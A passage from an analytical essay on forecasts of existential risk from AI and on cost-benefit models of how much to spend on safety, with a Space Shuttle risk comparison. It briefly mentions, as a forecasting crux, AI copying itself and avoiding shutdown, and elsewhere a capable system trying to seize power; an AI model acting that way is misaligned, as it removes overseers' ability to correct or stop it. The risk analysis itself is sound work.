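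People who know the subject may be less swayed by a change of format, but they should still respond to good arguments. The tournament tested this by paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted one another's forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views.

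They find this puzzling if the participants weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they can't be proved wrong for decades. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, since anyone who thinks the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet would forecast the same way.

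Some participants gave more mundane explanations. One recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast, then waiting more than a week for comments, by which time they no longer remembered the reasoning well. Another never had a really productive argument in a comment thread and kept wishing for calls. A better format might have brought the two sides closer.

In April and May 2023, the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. It had 22 participants, 11 concerned about AI and 11 sceptical. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the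 two groups read, wrote and talked by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
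| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| When AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The concerned group lowered its estimate by five percentage points and the sceptics raised theirs by 0.02, and many participants attributed their change to something other than the project's arguments. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so misunderstanding alone does not explain their disagreement. Both groups expected very capable AI, but the sceptics thought it would take centuries longer to displace people. They also thought that AI systems would less often develop dangerous goals, that killing every human would remain hard even for advanced AI, and that society would respond better to the danger.

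These differences arose because the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader thought this was unavoidable, because anybody who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the past. Another answered that this doesn't make long arguments about the future any more reliable, and that an argument's failure to persuade good forecasters is evidence against it. That second point has some force, though the superforecasters didn't persuade the concerned experts either.

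The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether AI evaluators such as METR would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would take such a demonstration more seriously than any theory, and years without one would reassure the concerned group. Yet even a top crux would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux, so the advances since 2023 may not have narrowed that gap.

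This limits what a government can gain by waiting. If a government is undecided about the $5 trillion measure, learning the true risk would be worth up to $1.85 trillion to it, but several years of evidence may deliver only a small part of that if a top question resolves only a twentieth of the disagreement. The disagreement matters less for the cheaper programme, which had a break-even probability of about 0.03%. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is four times that, if we treat existential catastrophe as equivalent to extinction. Many of the sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high.

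### An hour with one speaker

Newcomers' views are much easier to change. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes, then took questions and counterarguments from a moderator, Greg Kestin, for 35 minutes and questions from the audience for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Soares and Kestin, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

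Their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. This overstates the change, because the survey offered only seven ranges and a few changed answers can move a median near a boundary into the next range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered theirs and 54 gave the same answer as before.

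The people who knew least changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered theirs, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. Confidence also rose most among people with little prior knowledge. They might have learned something important or just agreed with the only invited speaker.

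The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effects of answering the same questions twice or wanting to please the speaker. A useful comparison would be an audience that heard a sceptic for an hour. If newcomers' estimates fell by 12 points after that talk, the Harvard result would be evidence about persuasion but very little evidence about AI.

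This rise hardly matters for an expected-value calculation, though. A precaution that is justified at a 50% risk is nearly always justified at 57%, whereas the change from percentages to odds could reverse the decision.

### How the forecasters have done so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and far more accurate than educated members of the public. Individually, however, they did no better than two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that current trends would continue.

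Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probabilities they assigned in 2022 to the results AI later achieved on three standard language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
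| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In each case the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of about 65, but only if the four results were independent. They had much the same cause (language models improved faster than people expected), so the real factor is probably much closer to what a single result would give.

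The experts did worse on climate technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the actual amount was 10,000. Their apparent insight into AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect technology to move quickly.

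Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews his own and others' forecasts. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most, but the actual score had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

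### Why a good score does not settle the risk

The tournament's data give little support for the argument that the experts were closer on AI and that their 3% chance of extinction therefore deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

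The absence of a catastrophe so far is also little use for judging the estimates. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.0001%. These forecasts imply survival probabilities of 99.98% and 99.9999%, so if humanity is still here in 2030, the result will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002. Even for a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, ten uneventful years would count against it by a factor of only about 1.1.

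Predicting what AI can do is also different from predicting how it will affect the world. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. A sceptic could fairly argue that the superforecasters misjudged test scores but understood how slowly society changes, and that extinction is a question about society. But a forecaster who always predicted that nothing would change would also have an excellent record, and would give extinction a probability of zero even when it was about to happen.

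The superforecasters' errors about AI progress should still have some effect on their risk estimates. The 2026 expert panel thought a catastrophe by 2100 was about five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. If the tournament's superforecasters had been assuming slow progress and the same ratio applied to extinction, their 0.38% would become 1.9%. That would reverse their decision on the $5 trillion measure, which breaks even at about 1.5%. However, the ratio comes from a different group's forecasts of a different event. Some of the superforecasters had also surely allowed for fast progress already, so 1.9% is better read as an upper limit on this correction.

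More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### The Space Shuttle

Engineers and managers at NASA, the American space agency, disagreed by a factor of about a thousand over the chance of losing a Space Shuttle, and events then showed that the engineers were closer. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger and its crew in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers put the chance at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected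 to lose only one.

NASA officials based their estimate on the argument that, because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Louis Ullian, a safety officer, had instead counted past failures and found 121 in nearly 2,900 rocket flights. Leaving out the early failures of new designs, Feynman thought a failure rate of about 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature rocket of this kind, and the Shuttle had two of them.

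By February 2011 the Shuttle had flown 132 times and NASA had lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights would have been about 38% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right for every flight, and less than one in a million if the managers' figure had been right. The managers were far more confident than their own reasoning could justify. If they had allowed a 10% chance that their reasoning was flawed and the engineers were right, the model-error formula would have given them a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight.

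The engineers were too optimistic as well. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reports a later NASA analysis that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which was Challenger's. On those figures, NASA had about a 7% chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss. The Shuttle's programme manager said in 2011 that there had been no way to know the real risk at the time, but that seems too generous, because Ullian's estimate from the record of older rockets was much closer than the managers' estimate.

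Shuttle managers had treated each safe return as evidence that the next flight would be safe. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal would fail, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that surviving the first shot in Russian roulette is little comfort for the next. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) found that the risk fell in steps, mainly after the two disasters had shown engineers what to fix, and did not fall appreciably over the first 25 flights.

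The Shuttle dispute shows that a very small official probability can reflect what an organization needs to be true. AI companies and governments have similar reasons to want a low number, although a few company leaders have publicly given high ones. The dispute doesn't show that the higher estimate is always right. People remember it because two crews died, and they rarely write about alarming estimates for machines that kept working.

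### Learning from smaller losses

Feynman pointed out that if the risk really had been 1 in 100,000, NASA would have needed an enormous number of flights to confirm it. By a statistical rule of thumb, N trials without a failure give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N. Establishing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. For a yearly risk of extinction, that would mean three million years without extinction. The risk would also have to stay constant throughout, but AI systems change in less than three months.

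Ordinary scoring also gives forecasters little reason to be careful with tiny probabilities. A common method penalizes them by the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 in 1,000 loses one millionth of a point, and a forecast of one in a million loses even less. The difference is negligible compared with the penalties on their other forecasts, although it could decide whether the $100 billion programme is worth funding.

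A larger probability would have been easier to test. Feynman noted that if the Shuttle's real risk was not so small, troubles and near failures would appear within a reasonable number of flights, as they did with the eroded seals. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a set of weekly AI-generated forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in September 2026, offers a way to apply the same idea to AI. Each figure is the median of four models' answers. The models also forecast harm from AI incidents at several levels of severity, and each level can be reached through deaths or an equivalent amount of illness or economic damage, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. Harford sees an advantage in this because people can observe the smaller losses, which may provide evidence about the larger ones.

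On 10 September the models' median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within twelve months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figure for 2050 was three times the human experts' 2%, and the individual models ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. (Harford's column later put it at under 5%.)

If the modelled chance of a disaster that kills at least a thousand people is 20% a year, and such disasters happen about once in five years, that is a reason to trust the models at that scale. Extrapolating to disasters that kill a tenth of humanity is harder, because a death toll of 820 million is 820,000 times as large. If death tolls follow a power law with a tail exponent of 0.9, about one in 210,000 of the disasters that kill at least a thousand people would be that large. With an exponent of 1.1, it would be one in 3.2 million,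 about fifteen times fewer, and a short record of small disasters would not be enough to distinguish the two exponents.

The small and large disasters may not have the same causes either. The eroded seals on early shuttle flights were a good warning because the same kind of gas leak later destroyed Challenger. We could learn something about careless use of AI from a botched software update that shuts down hospitals, but perhaps little about whether a much more capable system would try to seize power. And if small disasters frighten governments into action, as some of the 2026 panel expected, a decade with many of them would be a poor guide to the risk over the whole century.

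In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of ordinary questions. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) agrees that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on such questions, but notes that these are usually specialized systems, and that general models like ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. AI forecasters also tend to underestimate AI, as human forecasters do. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but OpenAI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, came out that September.

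For a decision about precaution, the most useful forecast would be of how much the precaution would reduce the risk, but there is the least evidence about forecasts of this kind. AIRO does include forecasts of how the risk depends on AI progress. When each model assumed that capabilities in six months would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42. The institute has also published preliminary forecasts that assume particular policies. But when it tested AI forecasters on conditional questions about a year before Alexander wrote, they did significantly worse than on unconditional ones.

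A correct answer to an "if" question can still mislead. Suppose governments sign a treaty only after a frightening accident. Catastrophe may then be more likely in the worlds with a treaty than in those without one, even if the treaty lowers the risk in every world where governments sign it. A government needs to know how the same world would go with and without the treaty, but nobody can rerun history to find out. So the institute's researchers are testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilizations, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens.

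## How much to spend on reducing the risk: cost-benefit models

The $100 billion programme had a fixed price and removed a fixed tenth of the risk. A real safety budget can be any size, and each additional dollar will probably reduce the risk by less than the one before, so a government has to decide where to stop. In the best-known model of that decision, by Jones, the optimal spending levels are surprisingly high.

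### The price of a 1% risk

Jones starts by comparing AI with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in the face of a 0.3% mortality risk. He reasons that spending on that scale could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous. He grants that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the best amount. Lashkari (2025), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, adds that Covid was clearly linked to individual deaths and the costs of responding were well defined, while it is less clear what spending on AI risk would achieve.

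The value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for a dangerous job, gives the calculation a firmer basis. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over two decades, that is roughly 5% of GDP a year.

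That figure is the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. By the same calculation, avoiding Covid's 0.3% mortality risk was worth $30,000 per person, while the lost 4% of GDP came to about $3,400 per person. But the right amount to spend depends on how much of the risk the money removes, so Jones needs a model to calculate it.

### The choice between consumption and safety

In the model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and *mitigation*, meaning spending that lowers the risk. After some years AI either kills everyone or does not, and the survivors never face the danger again. With income set at 1 and a share s going to mitigation, the person chooses s to maximize

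u(1 − s) + (1 − δ(s)) × β × V.

Here u is the wellbeing from present consumption, δ(s) is the extinction risk that remains after mitigation, V is the value of the rest of one's life, and β is a discount for waiting for it. s is best when one more dollar of mitigation adds as much expected future wellbeing as the lost consumption would have added today.

The risk falls with spending according to

δ(s) = δ<sub>0</sub> × [(1 − φ) + φ × e<sup>−ks</sup>], where k = −T × ln(1 − ξ).

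| Parameter | Meaning | Baseline | Range in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ<sub>0</sub> | Extinction risk without mitigation (the baseline risk) | 1% | 0–2% |
| φ | Share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| ξ | Share of that removable risk eliminated by spending one year's entire GDP | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
| V | Value of remaining life, in years of average consumption | 180 ($10 million) | 90–270 |
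| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |
| θ | Risk aversion | 2 | fixed |
| β | Discount factor | 0.99 a year | fixed |
| W<sub>F</sub> | Value of future generations | 0 | fixed |

At the baseline settings, k is 6.93, and spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending would bring it below 0.5%.

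Jones reduces V from 180 to 135, because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger arrives. Ten years of discounting then brings it down to about 122. With risk aversion of 2, optimal spending satisfies

e<sup>ks</sup> = k × φ × δ<sub>0</sub> × βV × (1 − s)<sup>2</sup>,

which at the baseline settings is e<sup>6.93s</sup> = 423 × δ<sub>0</sub> × (1 − s)<sup>2</sup>.

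For a 1% risk, optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, or about $4.9 trillion for the United States, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. For a 0.5% risk, it is 8.3% of GDP. Counting one future generation as large as the present one, with each life worth twice as much, raises optimal spending from 15.8% to 29.5%. Optimal spending can fall if the money is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk, optimal spending falls to 12.5%, because reducing the risk takes less money.

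Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the uncertain parameters evenly from the ranges in the table. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, typically because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. For comparison, DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times column, cites an estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on existential risk from AI in 2024. The estimate comes from grant databases, so it probably misses much of what AI companies spend themselves.

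### Ten years of spending at one year's cost

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the value of life used to calculate it. Spending 15.8% of income every year for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. If a life is worth 180 years of consumption, that reduction is worth 0.6 years of consumption even before discounting, which is less than half of what the plan costs.

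The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The risk function multiplies the effect of spending by T because the money is spent every year for ten years. But the equation compares the value of life, measured in years of consumption, with the cost of giving up the share s for only one year. Counting the cost for all ten years replaces 423 with 42.3. Each spending level is then optimal for a risk ten times as high, so the optimal level is 15.8% for a 10% risk and zero for a 1% risk.

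The break-even formula used for the $100 billion programme supports this correction. On the model's baseline assumptions, $100 billion would remove only about 0.11% of the risk, far less than the tenth assumed for that programme. With f at 0.11%, the formula gives a p* of about 2.6%, which is close to the corrected equation's threshold of 2.4% and far from the published equation's 0.24%.

The correction would also change the simulations: roughly recalculated, optimal spending would be zero in more than three quarters of the runs. The correction does not affect the quick calculation based on the value of a statistical life, because that calculation already spreads the $100,000 over the years.

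### Near the threshold

With no spending, the left side of the equation equals 1. If the right side is below 1, even the first dollar is not worth spending. In the published version, this happens when the baseline risk is below 1/423, or about 0.24%. The table gives optimal spending as a share of GDP at several levels of risk, with the other parameters at their baseline values.

| Baseline risk | Published equation | With all ten years' cost |
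|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25% | 0.6% | 0 |
| 0.3% | 2.7% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

In the published version, raising the risk by a fifth, from 0.25% to 0.3%, more than quadruples optimal spending, but raising it fivefold, from 2% to 10%, increases spending by only 70%. Once most of the removable risk is gone, another dollar achieves little and comes out of a smaller remaining income. The pattern is the same after the correction, except that spending is sensitive to small changes in risk at around 2% to 3% instead.

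The 2026 expert panel forecast a 0.08% chance that more than a tenth of humanity would be killed by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. In the published equation, a risk of 0.08% would justify spending nothing, and a risk of 1% would justify spending 15.8% of GDP. But these forecasts don't fit the model well, because the model covers the risk of extinction over ten years, more than twice the period of the forecasts.

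In the 2022 tournament, experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.4% and 0.05% a decade. Under the published equation, optimal spending is around 5% of GDP at the experts' rate and zero at the superforecasters'. With the full cost included, it is zero at both rates, unless much of the risk falls in the next decade or spending reduces the risk more than the model assumes.

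### How much the money buys

Nobody has spent a year's GDP on AI safety, so ξ is at least as much of a guess as the baseline risk, and changing it moves the threshold by as much.

| Assumption changed from baseline | Threshold, published equation | With all ten years' cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24% | 2.4% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of it | 0.73% | 7.3% |
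| A year's GDP eliminates 10% of it | 1.6% | 16% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 0.59% | 5.9% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 0.47% | 4.7% |

Two people who both put the risk at 1% could use the published equation and still disagree about whether to spend anything, if one thinks that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk and the other thinks it would eliminate a tenth. The equation contains the risk and the share of it that is removable only as a product, so halving either has the same effect on spending.

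The shape of the curve is another guess. From an assumption about the effect of spending $31 trillion, the model estimates that the first billion dollars would remove about one 90,000th of the risk. That seems pessimistic for about ten times the estimated annual spending in 2024. If the baseline risk is 1%, a billion dollars is worth spending if it removes more than one 34,000th of the risk, counting only Americans at $10 million each. The opportunities that researchers would fund first may well meet that threshold even if the case for spending trillions fails. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". At a 1% risk, that spending would have to remove at least 0.3% of the risk to be worthwhile, nearly three times what his curve implies.

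Some spending decisions don't depend on the baseline risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures safety spending in computing power and considers whether an AI company should take it from its customers or from its research on more capable models. Taking it from research delays both the better models and the point when that research ends and its computers become available to customers. Customers are therefore the better source if they would get more than 63.5% of the computing power once that research is finished. Below that share, capability research should contribute too.

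This threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe without extra safety work is 75% or 25%. In Gan's main scenario, extra safety research using computing power taken from customers lowers the 75% to 51% and the 25% to 14%. People who disagree about p(doom) could therefore agree on where the computing power should come from. But the model takes the size of the sacrifice as given, and choosing that size is the part of the decision that depends on the baseline risk.

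### Does a range of 0% to 2% build in the conclusion?

The result depends largely on the distribution assumed for the risk. Drawing the risk evenly from 0% to 2% makes it as likely to be above 1% as below, and gives it only about a one in eight chance of being below 0.24%, the published threshold for justifying any spending. Someone who has no idea of the risk might instead consider every order of magnitude between one in a million and 2% about equally likely. About 78% of the draws would then be below the threshold, and the mean risk would be 0.2%, which is also too low to justify any spending.

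Jones regards his range as conservative, since the median AI researcher in the survey led by Grace put the risk at 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When he extends the range to 10%, mean optimal spending rises to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs with no spending falls to 12.8%. Lashkari doubts that the survey is reliable enough for this purpose. He lists biases that could affect the answers, including overconfidence and the framing of the questions, and quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich's complaint that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people already worried about existential risk.

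The simulations also don't directly show how much a government should spend. Each run calculates the best spending for someone who knows the parameters, and the 8.1% is the average across runs. A government has to choose one budget without knowing the parameters. If only the baseline risk were uncertain, it should base that budget on the mean risk of 1%. The published equation would then give 15.8%, even though some of the possible risk levels would justify no spending.

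Lashkari raises the possibility of *ambiguity aversion*, which means judging each option by the worst probability one considers plausible. With a range of 0% to 2%, a government that followed this rule would act as if the risk were 2% and spend 23% of GDP, again using the published equation. But if the government also applied the rule to the effectiveness of spending, the worst case would be that money achieves nothing, and the best budget would be zero.

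### Large spending without future generations

Growiec and Prettner (2025) also favour spending much more. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they compare scenarios ranging from extreme abundance to extinction and find that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial investment in safety. The planner in their model would pay a great deal to avoid the risk, but this does not show that any available programme would remove it for that price.

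Shulman and Thornley begin with specific programmes. They rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis because they want an argument that a democratic government could use, and they think the usual appeal to future generations would justify too much. If the loss of those generations outweighs everything else, a government should impose extreme costs on its own citizens for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

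Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Toby Ord's estimates of the risk over the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Spread evenly over the decades, these estimates give the average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The measures they propose include prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect these measures to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

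A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five ninths of the population, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, gives a benefit of $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come at the start and all the benefits at the end, and discount by 7% a year. This leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. Their best guess is that the package would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a higher value per life and a lower discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

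The weak point is the assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This explains what the number means but isn't evidence for it. On their cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.06 points. If the total risk is 1.85% a decade, as Ord's figures imply, the package has to remove only a thirtieth of it to break even. If the total risk is 0.2%, it has to remove nearly a third, which is much harder to believe.

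Adding up the separate benefits of several measures can also overstate what they achieve together. In an example from Shulman and Thornley, safer laboratories and better monitoring would each halve a 1% risk from engineered pathogens. Either one alone would remove half a percentage point, but whichever came second would remove only a quarter of a point.

Pandemics account for most of the $400 billion, and there is independent evidence for that part of the case. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points is worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. Nobody can make a similar argument for AI from past disasters. But the AI part of the package costs at most $10 billion, and on the same cautious assumptions it pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about 0.0015 points. That is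 about one part in 700 of the risk if AI has a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe this decade, and 3% of the risk if the chance is only 0.05%. A 3% reduction would be hard for a research programme to achieve, but not implausible, so the case for this modest budget holds under much more disagreement about the risk than the case for spending several percent of GDP.

### From one person's risk to everyone's death

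All of these results rest on a value of life that economists infer mostly from workers who face small risks to their own lives. Pindyck and Martin (2017), in *Averting Catastrophes that Kill*, warn that this value does not measure what anyone would pay to avoid certain death, which they expect would be much more. It also may not add up sensibly across a whole population, since the total can easily exceed the value of everything a country will produce in the next 40 years.

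One approach is to treat death as an equivalent loss of consumption. If risk aversion is 2 and a life is worth seven times what a person consumes over a lifetime, dying is as bad as losing 87.5% of one's consumption, so an event that kills everyone is as bad as an 87.5% fall in everyone's consumption. An event that kills a tenth of the population is as bad as a 41% fall. Killing ten times as many people only about doubles the equivalent loss, because nobody can lose more than all of their consumption.

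This limit matters less for the $100 billion programme, because each American would pay a small amount for a small reduction in risk. The studies measure this kind of trade, although here the risk is that everyone would die at once.

Valuing larger reductions in risk takes more care, because each further reduction is worth less once people have spent money on the earlier ones. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* considers changes in the risk of death of nearly 1% in a single year, several orders of magnitude larger than those in most regulatory analyses, and adjusts the value of a statistical life accordingly. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* also mentions that the size of the risk might justify a lower value. Jones's model makes a similar adjustment through risk aversion. Once people are giving up 15.8% of their income, losing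 another dollar hurts about 1.4 times as much as losing the first.

A very high risk instead raises the amount a person would pay to reduce it. Someone who will probably die anyway has less reason to hold on to their money, which Pindyck and Martin, following earlier work, call the "dead anyway" effect. If money is worthless to the dead, a 50% risk of death doubles what a person would pay for a given reduction in risk, whereas a 1% risk raises it by only about 1%. The effect therefore matters for people with a very high p(doom) and hardly at all for those near the thresholds above.

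Extinction may also be worse than the sum of the individual deaths, a possibility Lashkari raises. A worker who accepts a dangerous job for higher pay expects their children and their country to outlive them. We can't infer from wage data how much more the same worker would pay to protect their children and country too, so $10 million per life could be too low for extinction even if it is right for traffic accidents.

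People would also pay to avoid catastrophes unrelated to AI. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, find that people should be willing to give up 10% or more of annual consumption to avoid major pandemics. A society that has already paid that much has less left for AI safety and feels each further sacrifice more. Governments therefore can't work out the right budget for each danger separately and add up the results.

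## Whether to build advanced AI, and how long to wait: models of the benefits forgone

So far, precaution has mostly cost money. A ban on advanced AI, or a long pause, would also forgo the benefits AI would have brought, such as faster growth, better medicine and perhaps much longer lives. In models of this tradeoff, the highest risk of extinction worth accepting ranges from about 2% to 97%. Most of that range comes from differences in what the models count as a benefit, and very little comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

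### Growth in exchange for risk

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones models the tradeoff between economic growth and the risk of extinction. In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, and each year of running it brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society decides how many years to run the AI, then switches it off and lives on the wealth it has built up.

One more year of AI therefore raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of death. That is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than ten times a year's consumption. Jones estimates that the ratio is about six today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for another dollar, and the AI should run until the ratio reaches ten.

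How soon that happens depends on risk aversion. With logarithmic utility (a risk aversion of 1), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. The figure then rises slowly and reaches ten only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 33%. With a risk aversion of 3, each doubling adds only a quarter as much as the one before, and society should switch the AI off after 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2%. On these numbers, even limitless wealth would raise wellbeing by only a twelfth, so no amount of growth could justify a one-off risk above 8%.

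The same rule gives very different answers when the annual risk changes.

| Annual risk | Years of AI, risk aversion 1 | Total risk accepted | Years of AI, risk aversion 3 | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 5.7 | 2.8% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 2.4 | 2.4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The break-even annual risk is 10% divided by six, or about 1.7%, at any level of risk aversion. A society with logarithmic utility would run the AI for 40 years at an annual risk of 1% but would not run it at all at 2%, so a change of one percentage point reverses its decision. People who think AI is safer accept a larger total risk, because they run it for longer.

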